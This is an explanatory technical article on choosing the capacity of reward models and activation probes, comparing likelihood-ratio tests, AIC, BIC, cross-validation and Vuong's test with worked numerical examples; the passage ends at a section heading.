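# Choosing the capacity of reward models and probes: over-fitting, under-fitting and information criteria

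## Reward models, probes and what capacity means

A reward model is a model trained to score answers to prompts, giving higher scores to the answers people prefer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the internal activations of a frozen language model. These activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. They use probes to study what a language model represents and, more recently, to monitor what users ask of it.

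Anyone who trains a reward model or probe has to decide how flexible to make it. A model that is too flexible fits noise in the sample, and one that is not flexible enough misses real patterns. Statisticians have long studied this choice, which they call model selection. Their tools for making it include likelihood-ratio tests, information criteria and cross-validation. In their standard forms, these tools assume independent examples, but the examples used to train reward models and probes are seldom independent.

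### Reward models

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models on people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred.

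The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, rewrites each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number, and divides top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$. The probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

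$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. If the two answers get equal scores, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Minimising the average loss is maximum-likelihood estimation. It finds the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so any constant that the model adds to both scores cancels, and comparison data cannot determine it.

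The score normally comes from a pretrained language model (the backbone) with a small linear layer (the head) on top. The head takes the backbone's final activation vector $h$ and returns one number, $w \cdot h + b$. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the same loss to train models that score an image against the prompt that produced it.

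### Probes

A probe takes a language model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes $f_l(x)$ for the activations of model $f$ at layer $l$ on text $x$, and the probe is a function $g$ that predicts some property of $x$ from those activations. Early studies tried to predict grammatical properties, such as parts of speech. Later work used probes for monitoring. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trains them to recognise requests for help with cyber-attacks. Probes are attractive because the language model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

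The simplest common form is logistic regression, usually called a linear probe. A layer produces one activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average these into a single vector $z$ before computing

$$p = \sigma(w_0 + w \cdot z)$$

where $w$ holds one weight per activation, $w_0$ is an intercept and $p$ is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log p$ for a text that has the property and $-\log(1-p)$ for one that doesn't. A monitor then raises a flag whenever $p$ exceeds some threshold.

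Reward models and probes are more similar than their uses suggest. If a developer freezes the backbone of a reward model and trains only the head, the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, where $w$ is the head's weight vector and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the activation vectors for the two answers. The loss is then that of a logistic probe with no intercept and with $h_c - h_r$ as its input. Much of what statisticians know about logistic regression applies directly to this case, though less directly when the backbone is also trained.

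### The dials that set capacity

Capacity is the range of functions a model can fit. The number of parameters is one rough measure of it, and developers of reward models have several ways of changing it:

- The size of the backbone. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, train reward models on backbones of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, works with 150 and 400 million.
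- Which layers to train. The choices run from the head alone, through the last few layers (Su and colleagues try the last four), to every parameter in the network.
- The rank of an adapter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and learns an update $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Su and colleagues go as low as rank 2. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses rank 256, on the expectation that adapters of that size will behave much like full training.
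- Training time. A pretrained model starts from fixed values and can move only so far from them in a few steps. Lambert gives one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, as the commonest practice, and the reason is fear of over-fitting.
- The strength of a penalty. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and a stronger pull leaves less room for elaborate fits.

The most basic way to vary a probe's capacity is to change the number of features, meaning the activations it may use. Oldfield and colleagues also vary the polynomial order by adding products of activations to the linear probe. Order 1 is the linear probe, order 2 adds a weight for every pair of activations, and higher orders add weights for larger groups. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and an unrestricted order-2 probe has about 8.4 million more, so they restrict the higher-order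 weights to a low-rank form. A probe can also be made more flexible by adding a hidden layer between the activations and the output, and the width of that layer can be varied. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) reduce the width from 1,000 hidden units to 2. They also vary weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training), the number of training steps and the number of training sentences.

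Parameter count is an incomplete measure of capacity. Weight decay and early stopping restrict what a model will fit without changing the count, and a frozen backbone adds billions of parameters but no flexibility. Some ways of changing capacity produce nested models, in which the smaller model is the larger one with some parameters fixed, and this matters for some selection tools. For example, a linear probe is an order-2 probe with every order-2 weight fixed at zero, and a rank-2 adapter is a rank-8 adapter with some columns fixed at zero. Two backbones of different sizes, each pretrained separately, are not nested.

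### Over-fitting and under-fitting

Over-fitting means fitting features of the training sample that do not recur in new data from the intended population. Suppose a company has 60 comparisons, a handful of them about cooking, and in that handful the preferred answer happens to open with "Certainly". A reward model with every parameter free can lower its training loss by adding a bonus for "Certainly" in answers about cooking. If the word makes no difference to preferences on the next thousand cooking questions, the bonus only adds errors. But if the annotators really do like the word, and the product is intended for people like them, the bonus reflects a real preference and is not over-fitting.

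A model under-fits when it is too restricted to express a real pattern. Suppose a reward model's score is a single weight times the number of words. If people want long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones, a positive weight fails on the easy questions and a negative weight fails on the hard ones, however much data is used for training. Su and colleagues describe a less artificial restriction, a variant in which the score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image is a good one for the prompt. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so under the loss they give, this variant can never be more than 73 per cent confident in a preference, however one-sided the votes are.

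Probes over-fit easily because activation vectors are long. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can perfectly separate any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, even one assigned by tossing a coin, provided that the vectors have no special alignment. A perfect score on 500 training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a pattern that holds beyond those texts. When a probe can separate the training texts, the logistic loss has no minimum, since doubling all the weights of a separating probe always lowers it, so weight decay or a stopping rule determines where training ends.

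The same linear probe can under-fit. Suppose activation $z_1$ is 1 when a question is in French and 0 otherwise, $z_2$ is the same for the answer, and the probe has to detect a mismatch between the two languages. The score $w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$ must be positive when exactly one activation is on, which requires $w_0 + w_1 > 0$ and $w_0 + w_2 > 0$. It must be negative when neither or both are on, which requires $w_0 < 0$ and $w_0 + w_1 + w_2 < 0$. Adding the first pair gives $2w_0 + w_1 + w_2 > 0$, but adding the second pair gives $2w_0 + w_1 + w_2 < 0$, so no linear probe can detect the mismatch. An order-2 probe can, with the score $-0.5 + z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2$. How often real properties have this structure is an open question. Many researchers hold that language models represent high-level concepts as single directions in activation space, which would suit linear probes, but Oldfield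 and colleagues cite growing evidence of exceptions.

### Training, validation and test data

None of this is visible in the training loss alone. A larger model can always fit the training data at least as well as a smaller model nested within it, but a better fit does not imply better prediction, as Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) state in *Model Selection Techniques*. Practitioners therefore divide their examples into three sets. They use training data to fit the parameters, validation data to choose settings such as adapter rank, polynomial order, stopping point and threshold, and test data, ideally only once, to estimate how well the finished model will perform. A validation loss that rises while the training loss is still falling is the classic sign of over-fitting.

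The third portion is necessary because choosing a probe by its validation score is also a form of fitting. If someone tries twenty probes that all guess at random on 100 validation texts with evenly split labels, the best will typically score about 59 per cent by luck alone. On fresh test data, the same probe would score about 50 per cent.

Papers differ in how they split their data. Oldfield and colleagues randomly split their training set 80/20 into training and validation parts and use a separate test set. Kramár and colleagues separate their data more strictly. No prompt occurs in more than one portion, and the validation and test data come from different distributions, so that a threshold tuned on one distribution is tested on another.

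### What a selector is for

Ding and colleagues separate two aims of model selection, prediction and inference. For prediction, the chosen model should do about as well on new data as the best candidate would, so it hardly matters which of several nearly tied candidates is chosen. For inference, the model should reveal the true structure behind the data, so one that wins a near-tie by luck is misleading. These aims can conflict. When the true structure has many parameters and there are few data, estimating all of them adds more error than leaving some out, so a smaller, false model predicts better. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) notes that some researchers distinguish AIC and BIC, two formulas that weigh fit against the number of parameters, on this basis.

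Prediction is the natural aim for reward models, since nobody supposes that human preference truly has the form of a 4-billion-parameter network. Prediction on ordinary held-out answers may still be too easy a test, because developers then train a language model against the reward model's score, and too much of this training lowers real quality (over-optimisation). Probes more often raise the question of structure, because whether a linear or an order-2 probe is right can depend on how a language model stores a concept.

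*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes probes, which are meant to measure how easily a property can be decoded, from ordinary classifiers, which aim at high performance. Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. If the activations preserve all the information in the text, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe for parts of speech could identify the word and memorise that "table" is usually a noun. Since "table" will also appear in the test data, this probe predicts well there and is not over-fitting in the ordinary sense, but its accuracy is little evidence of whether the language model represents grammar.

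Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov's survey contrasts those who favour simple probes with Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. The disagreement is largely about whether to measure if the information is present or how easily it can be extracted. A developer who only wants to catch harmful requests can mostly ignore this disagreement until the probe is used on text unlike its training data and whatever shortcut it learned stops working.

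### Independent examples, and groups of examples that are not

Two examples are independent when the outcome of one gives no help in guessing the outcome of the other, beyond what the population as a whole already tells. A hundred people drawn at random and asked one question each give a hundred independent answers, near enough. Ten people asked ten questions each do not, because each person's habits colour ten answers at once. The second survey has as many rows and less information. Several kinds of group produce this effect in data for reward models and probes:

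- Prompts. Comparisons that share a prompt share its topic, its difficulty and whatever is ambiguous in it.
- Responses. An answer with an obvious blunder will lose most of the comparisons it enters, so those comparisons largely repeat one fact.
- Annotators. One person's taste, and one person's misreading of the instructions, runs through everything that person labels.
- Sentences. A probe for parts of speech treats each word as an example, but words in a sentence share its grammar, and a language model typically computes each word's activations from the words around it.
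- Source datasets. Texts that one team collected for one purpose tend to share a style and a labelling rule. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tests probes for malicious requests on datasets absent from their training, to find out whether they detect harm or surface patterns.

Aouad and colleagues sample 600 answers to each prompt and form 300 pairs from them, with no sampled answer in more than one pair. This removes the dependence that comes from sharing answers, but all 300 comparisons still share the prompt. In their theory, they assume that the noise in the labels is independent once the true quality of the answers is fixed. This is weaker than assuming that the comparisons themselves are independent, since comparisons that involve the same answer still depend on the same unknown quality.

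The way comparisons are grouped also determines what a validation score measures. If a developer splits comparisons at random, comparisons from the same prompt can land in both the training and validation sets, and a reward model can score higher by memorising that prompt's quirks. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together prevents this, but it doesn't test how well the model generalises to new annotators. Which groups to keep whole depends on whether the model will be used on new prompts from the same users, to predict new people's judgements, or on text from new sources.

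## Choosing between two small probes with tests, information criteria and cross-validation

An invented example shows how the standard tools can disagree. A developer has 1,000 independent texts, each with ten activations and a yes-or-no label. A linear probe has ten weights and an intercept, or 11 parameters. A quadratic probe adds a weight for each of the 10 squares and 45 pairwise products of the activations, for a total of 66 parameters. The developer fits both by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood, the sum over texts of the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, is -420 for the linear probe and -370 for the quadratic one. Their average training losses are therefore 0.42 and 0.37.

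The linear probe is nested in the quadratic one, so the quadratic probe was certain to fit at least as well. The developer has to decide whether a gain of 50 is large for 55 extra parameters.

| Tool | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | rejected: the statistic is 100, the 5% critical value 73.3 | | quadratic |
| AIC | 840 + 2 × 11 = 862 | 740 + 2 × 66 = 872 | linear |
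| BIC | 840 + 6.91 × 11 ≈ 916 | 740 + 6.91 × 66 ≈ 1,196 | linear |

All three tools favour the quadratic probe if twice the gain in log-likelihood, here 100, exceeds a threshold. Because the tools estimate different things, the threshold is 73.3 for the test, 110 for AIC (2 for each extra parameter) and 380 for BIC (the logarithm of 1,000, about 6.91, for each extra parameter).

### The likelihood-ratio test

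The test starts from the hypothesis that all 55 extra weights are zero in the population. Its statistic is

$$2(\ell_{\text{quad}} - \ell_{\text{lin}}) = 2(-370 + 420) = 100$$

where $\ell$ is the maximised log-likelihood. Wilks's theorem, from 1938, says that if the hypothesis is true and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters that the smaller model fixes.

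Near its peak, the log-likelihood is shaped roughly like an upside-down bowl. The estimated weights are roughly normally distributed around their true values, and the bowl is steepest in the directions where they vary least. The steepness and the variation cancel, so each unnecessary weight adds the square of a standard normal variable to twice the log-likelihood. The sum of 55 such squares averages 55 and exceeds 73.3 one time in twenty. It reaches 100 about twice in 10,000, so the developer rejects the linear probe.

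Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, set out the conditions for using the likelihood-ratio test with a logistic model. The examples must be independent, the number of features must stay fixed as the sample grows, and a unique maximum-likelihood estimate must exist. The data must also determine every parameter of the larger model. This condition fails for a probe with a hidden layer, because if a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights have no effect on the fit.

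Rejection means that at least one of the 55 weights is probably not zero. This is a weak conclusion, since few weights in a model of real text are exactly zero, and with a large enough sample the test will reject almost any restriction. Rejection also doesn't show whether the quadratic probe, with all 55 weights estimated from 1,000 texts, would predict better than the probe without them.

### AIC

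Hirotugu Akaike designed his criterion in the early 1970s to estimate how well a fitted model predicts new data. The derivation uses the same bowl. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter values with the lowest loss over the whole population. The fitted values do better than $\theta^*$ on the training sample, because the developer fitted them to that sample. Their advantage in log-likelihood averages $k/2$, where $k$ is the number of parameters. On a new sample of the same size they do worse than $\theta^*$, again by $k/2$ on average. The training log-likelihood is therefore too high by about $k$, which gives

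$$\text{expected loss per new example} \approx \frac{-\ell + k}{n} = \frac{\text{AIC}}{2n}, \qquad \text{AIC} = -2\ell + 2k$$

The estimates for the two probes are 0.431 and 0.436. The quadratic probe is 0.05 better than the other probe in training, but an estimated 0.005 worse on new texts.

The test and AIC are consistent here. If the extra weights were all zero, the statistic would average 55, so the excess of 45 estimates how much the quadratic terms could improve the fit if their weights were known exactly. Error in estimating those weights takes away 55 on the same scale. The quadratic pattern is probably real, but 1,000 texts are too few to estimate it well enough to improve the probe. The difference between 45 and 55 is the 10-point gap between the two AIC values, which is small because the statistic would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 17.

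AIC is more lenient than a 5% likelihood-ratio test when the larger probe has up to seven extra parameters, and stricter when it has eight or more. With one extra parameter, twice the gain in log-likelihood must exceed 3.84 to pass the test, but only 2 for AIC to favor the larger probe. AIC's threshold rises by 2 with each extra parameter, while the test's critical value rises more slowly on average.

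AIC doesn't require nested models, but it needs independent examples and a sample that is large relative to $k$. Its penalty of $2k$ also assumes that the model is close to correct. If it isn't, the right penalty depends on how much the gradients vary between examples and can be larger or smaller than $2k$.

### BIC

Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 as an approximation to the evidence, which is the probability that a model gives the data after averaging over its parameters:

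$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $M$ the model and $p(\theta)$ the prior, a distribution over parameter values fixed before seeing the data. Most of this integral comes from parameter values near the peak of the likelihood, so it is roughly the height of the peak times its volume. The peak's width in each direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with $k$ parameters the volume shrinks in proportion to $n^{-k/2}$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by -2 gives

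$$-2\log p(D \mid M) \approx -2\ell + k \log n = \text{BIC}$$

A model with many parameters spreads its prior over many values that fit badly, and the second term is the price of that.

BIC drops every term that doesn't grow with the sample, including those that depend on the prior. With 55 extra parameters, these terms can change which probe is favoured. The BIC difference of 280 corresponds to odds of $e^{140}$ in favour of the linear probe. Suppose the data are equally informative about each extra weight, and each has a normal prior centred on zero. A prior about 32 times as wide as the standard error of the estimates reproduces BIC's odds, but one slightly narrower than the standard error gives odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the quadratic probe. BIC is therefore strong evidence against the quadratic probe only for someone who expected its extra weights to be large. Computing the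 marginal likelihoods directly, with an explicit prior, avoids this hidden assumption.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates the loss on new examples without a penalty formula. In $k$-fold cross-validation (here $k$ is the number of folds, not parameters), the developer divides the examples into $k$ equal parts, or folds, trains on all but one, measures the loss on the remaining part, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The average of these $k$ losses is the estimate.

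Cross-validation doesn't require a correct model, a bowl-shaped likelihood or even a likelihood. The held-out examples must be independent of the training examples, and every step that uses the labels, such as picking the ten activations, has to happen inside each fold. With ten folds, each probe in the example trains on 900 texts, so cross-validation estimates the loss of a probe trained on less data than the full set. The approximation behind AIC predicts average scores of about 0.432 for the linear probe and 0.440 for the quadratic one. The linear probe should win by a slightly wider margin than under AIC, because a smaller training set hurts the larger probe more. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.01, so a single run could easily favor the quadratic probe.

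Cross-validation with as many folds as examples is called leave-one-out cross-validation. In 1977 Mervyn Stone proved that, under AIC's conditions, it selects the same model as AIC in large samples. Leaving out an example makes the fitted parameters suit it slightly less well, which lowers the log-probability of its label. If the model is correct, these reductions add up over the sample to about the number of parameters, which is AIC's correction. Unlike AIC, leave-one-out also adjusts for the error when the model is wrong.

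### Prediction against identification

The tools switch to the quadratic probe at different sample sizes. If the estimate of 45 is accurate, the quadratic terms are worth 45 points for every 1,000 texts. On average, the test would then start to reject the linear probe at about 400 texts, AIC would switch at about 1,200, and BIC would switch at about 10,000. The quadratic probe starts to predict better at the same point where AIC switches, so BIC selects the probe that predicts worse between 1,200 and 10,000 texts. At 5,000 texts, the extra loss is about 0.017 per text.

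BIC is more reliable than AIC when the extra weights are zero. Its threshold rises with the sample size, so the chance of wrongly including them falls towards zero. BIC is consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the true model tends to one as the sample grows, provided that model is among the candidates. AIC is not consistent, because a single irrelevant feature lowers it whenever the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2, which happens by chance about 16 per cent of the time however large the sample is.

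Jun Shao showed in 1993 that leave-one-out cross-validation for linear models has the same weakness. Cross-validation is consistent only if the share of data held out for scoring approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows, while the training part also keeps growing. Ordinary tenfold cross-validation, which holds out 10 per cent, doesn't meet this condition. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no consistent method can also match AIC's worst-case rate of prediction error. To exclude irrelevant weights with near certainty, a method must keep raising its threshold as the sample grows. It then excludes some nonzero weights that are just below the threshold but large enough to be worth estimating.

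Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, simulated data from linear models with six candidate variables, of which three mattered, at sample sizes from 50 to 6,400. As the sample grew, BIC's rate of finding exactly the right three approached 1, while AIC's levelled off at about 0.69. They also tried the LASSO, a regression whose penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. When they chose the penalty by tenfold cross-validation, the rate never exceeded 0.23, because the LASSO kept too many irrelevant variables. Their simulations with logistic models led to the same conclusions. These results support using BIC to identify relevant variables when the true model is among the candidates. They don't show that BIC predicts better, because Xu and colleagues didn't score the methods on prediction error.

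AIC or cross-validation is better for choosing a probe that only has to flag requests, while BIC is better for finding out whether a concept has a quadratic component, provided that one of the candidates is close to the truth.

### When random labels are separable

The two-probe example has 15 texts for each parameter of the larger probe. Real probes often have far fewer texts per parameter, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist.

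Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how often random labels are linearly separable, meaning that some linear probe classifies every example correctly. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions with no special alignment (no $d$ of them linearly dependent), and consider only probes without an intercept. Of the $2^n$ ways to label the points, the number that such a probe can separate is

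$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first $n$ points extends to at least one separable labelling of $n+1$ points. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so there are $C(n,d-1)$ such labellings. Therefore $C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

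Dividing the number of separable labellings by $2^n$ gives the probability that random labels are separable. This equals the probability of fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half when $n = 2d$. With four points in the plane, 8 of the 16 labellings are separable. In high dimensions, the probability falls sharply around $n = 2d$. A probe with 4,096 weights can separate random labels on 8,000 texts with probability 0.98, on 8,192 with probability 0.5 and on 8,400 with probability 0.01.

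Cover extended the count to curved boundaries, where $d$ is the number of weights. The linear probe in the example can typically separate random labels on about 22 texts and the quadratic probe on about 132, so neither comes close to doing so on 1,000. An unrestricted order-2 probe on 4,096 activations has 8.4 million weights and could separate random labels on almost 17 million texts.

He also calculated how often a separable training set leaves the class of a new example undetermined. With random labels and fewer than about $2d$ examples, there are nearly always two separating probes that classify the new example differently. Even with $4d$ examples, this happens about a third of the time.

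Cover's result applies to labels that are unrelated to the features and evenly split. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended it to other labels, for features with a normal distribution. They found that separation is more common in both of the situations that developers of monitoring probes usually face:

- Uneven labels. If 90 per cent of the labels are the same, random labels stay separable until the ratio of features to examples falls to about 0.255, instead of 0.5. For 4,096 activations, that means about 16,000 texts.
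- Informative features. The better the features predict the label, the more examples it takes to prevent separation. In the limit of a perfect signal, no fixed number of examples per feature is enough.

The strong correlations among activations don't change the threshold. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) notes that, for balanced labels, the threshold depends only on the ratio of features to examples and the overall strength of the signal. These results are for very large samples. For finite samples, *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows that separation stays likely while the sample is small compared with the number of features multiplied by the signal strength.

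The likelihood-ratio test, AIC and BIC are useless when a probe separates the training data perfectly. The derivations of Wilks's theorem, AIC and BIC all start from a peak in the log-likelihood, and a separating probe has no such peak. If both probes separate the training data, both log-likelihoods approach zero, and so does the likelihood-ratio statistic. AIC and BIC then select the probe with fewer parameters. Cross-validation still works, provided that training uses a penalty or a stopping rule.

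### The likelihood-ratio test with many features

The test can also fail when the estimate exists. Sur and colleagues simulated 4,000 examples with 1,200 features and labels assigned by coin toss, then tested each weight separately. Since no feature mattered, 5 per cent of the p-values should have been below 0.05, but 11.1 per cent were. At the 0.001 level, the test gave 7.5 times as many false positives as it should have. The Bartlett correction, a standard small-sample adjustment, only reduced the 11.1 per cent to 7.0 per cent.

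Wilks's theorem assumes that the number of features is negligible compared with the sample size. When it isn't, errors in the other weights add to the variation in the weight being tested. Sur and colleagues proved that the likelihood-ratio statistic then follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by a factor greater than one, which depends on the ratio of features to examples. At a ratio of 0.3, the factor is about 1.5. After they divided the statistic by this factor, 5.01 per cent of the p-values were below 0.05.

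Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated data with real signal, using 4,000 examples and 800 features, half of which mattered. Of the p-values for irrelevant features, 10.8 per cent were below 0.05, even though a common rule of thumb treats five examples per feature as safe. In a similar simulation, the estimated weights were too large by about 50 per cent on average. Such weights push predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a monitor that raises a flag above a fixed probability would be overconfident.

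The two-probe example has 0.066 parameters per text, so the distortion should be modest. For a higher ratio of 0.1 and roughly the same signal strength, the theory of Sur and Candès gives a factor of 1.17. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic of 100 by 1.17 leaves about 86, still above the 5% threshold of 73.3. This is only a rough check, because the theorem covers removing a few features from a large model, and the example removes 55 of 66 parameters. AIC relies on the same approximation as Wilks's theorem, so its penalty of 2 per parameter also becomes unreliable when there are many features.

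### Effective degrees of freedom

In practice, developers rarely fit large probes by pure maximum likelihood. They usually add an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, to the total loss, where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A finite estimate then exists even for separable data. For such a probe, the usual replacement for the parameter count is the effective degrees of freedom:

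$$\text{df}(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{d_j + \lambda}$$

The $d_j$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top W X$, where $X$ is the matrix of activations and $W$ is a diagonal matrix with the entry $p_i(1-p_i)$ for each text. Each eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about one direction in weight space. A direction counts as almost one parameter when $d_j$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and as almost none when $d_j$ is much smaller. An unpenalised intercept counts as one full parameter.

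Suppose a probe on 4,096 activations has 100 directions with an eigenvalue of 90 and 3,996 with an eigenvalue of 0.1. With $\lambda = 10$, the first group contributes 90 effective parameters and the second about 40. Including the intercept, the probe has about 131 effective parameters out of 4,097.

Replacing $k$ by $\text{df}(\lambda)$ in AIC gives an approximate criterion for penalised probes, and it changes the outcome of the two-probe example. Suppose the developer penalises only the 55 quadratic weights, the data are equally informative about each of them, and the penalty shrinks each to 45 per cent of its unpenalised value. The quadratic part then has about 25 effective parameters, the log-likelihood falls from -370 to about -385, and AIC is about 842, which is 20 lower than for the linear probe and 30 lower than for the unpenalised quadratic probe. This comparison is slightly biased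 towards the penalised probe, because the amount of shrinkage was set using the same data. Even so, keeping the quadratic terms and shrinking them would probably predict better than either of the original probes.

This substitution is less well justified for BIC. BIC's $\log n$ comes from a posterior peak that narrows in every direction as data accumulate, but in directions where the penalty dominates, the penalty sets the peak's width.

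### Models that are not nested

A developer may also compare probes on two different layers. Neither probe is a special case of the other, so Wilks's theorem doesn't apply, but AIC, BIC and cross-validation do. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) used BIC to make this kind of comparison among models of people's choices between energy policies, and a neural network scored best. The paper also included Gaussian processes, which have no fixed list of weights, so it is not obvious what to count as their parameters when computing BIC.

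A difference in AIC or BIC also comes with no measure of its uncertainty. Quang Vuong's test, from 1989, supplies one. For each example $i$, let $m_i$ be the log-probability that model A gives to the observed label minus the log-probability that model B gives to it. The statistic is

$$V = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{m}}{s_m}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the mean of these differences and $s_m$ their standard deviation. As *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (2018) points out, this resembles a paired t-test. If both models are equally close to the truth, $V$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 1,000 texts, a mean difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.4, $V$ is 1.58, and the developer can't tell which layer is better.

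Before this comparison, Vuong's procedure tests whether the two models are distinguishable. If neither layer contained any information about the label, both probes would reduce to an intercept, the differences would be almost zero for every text, and the normal approximation would fail. *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) warns that this preliminary test can distort the error rate of the whole procedure.

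Vuong's test does not require either model to be correct, as *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014) stresses. This makes it suitable for probes but limits what a result can show. *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) criticises the test because it handles only two models and cannot reveal that both are wrong. The test also uses training log-likelihoods, which favour the model with more parameters unless the developer adds a penalty. Held-out texts remove that problem, and an ordinary paired comparison of losses is then enough.

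Research on human preferences offers a real choice between non-nested models. In this work, people compare segments, which are short stretches of behaviour by an agent such as a vehicle on a grid. The usual model assumes that people compare partial returns, the total reward collected in each segment. Its rival assumes that they compare regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, define the regret of a segment as

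$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total future reward from state $s_t$ if the agent acts optimally, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total if it first takes action $a_t$ and acts optimally afterwards. Both models apply the sigmoid to the difference between the two segments.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of -2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, because each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it. The regret model therefore gives a probability of 0.98 that the first segment is preferred. If a person prefers the first segment, the cross-entropy loss is 0.69 under partial return and 0.02 under regret.

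*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) compared the two models on human preferences by this loss and found that the regret model described those preferences better. The models differ only in the quantity they compute for each segment, so the regret model's better fit doesn't come from having more parameters. The choice of model also affects what a system learns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the training assumes partial return. The learned function then estimates how much worse each action is than the best one, rather than the reward.

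The finding is limited because the experiments used only tasks with deterministic outcomes. In these tasks regret is identical to a third quantity, the change in expected return, so the data cannot separate those two explanations. People's judgements also depend on how researchers collect them. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by partial return or by regret, the participants' preferences moved close to whichever model they had learned. A better fit therefore describes people under particular instructions. The finding also matters less for chatbots at present, because most training on human feedback treats an answer as a single decision, and for single decisions the two models make effectively the same predictions.

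## Many comparisons from one prompt: InstructGPT and effective sample size

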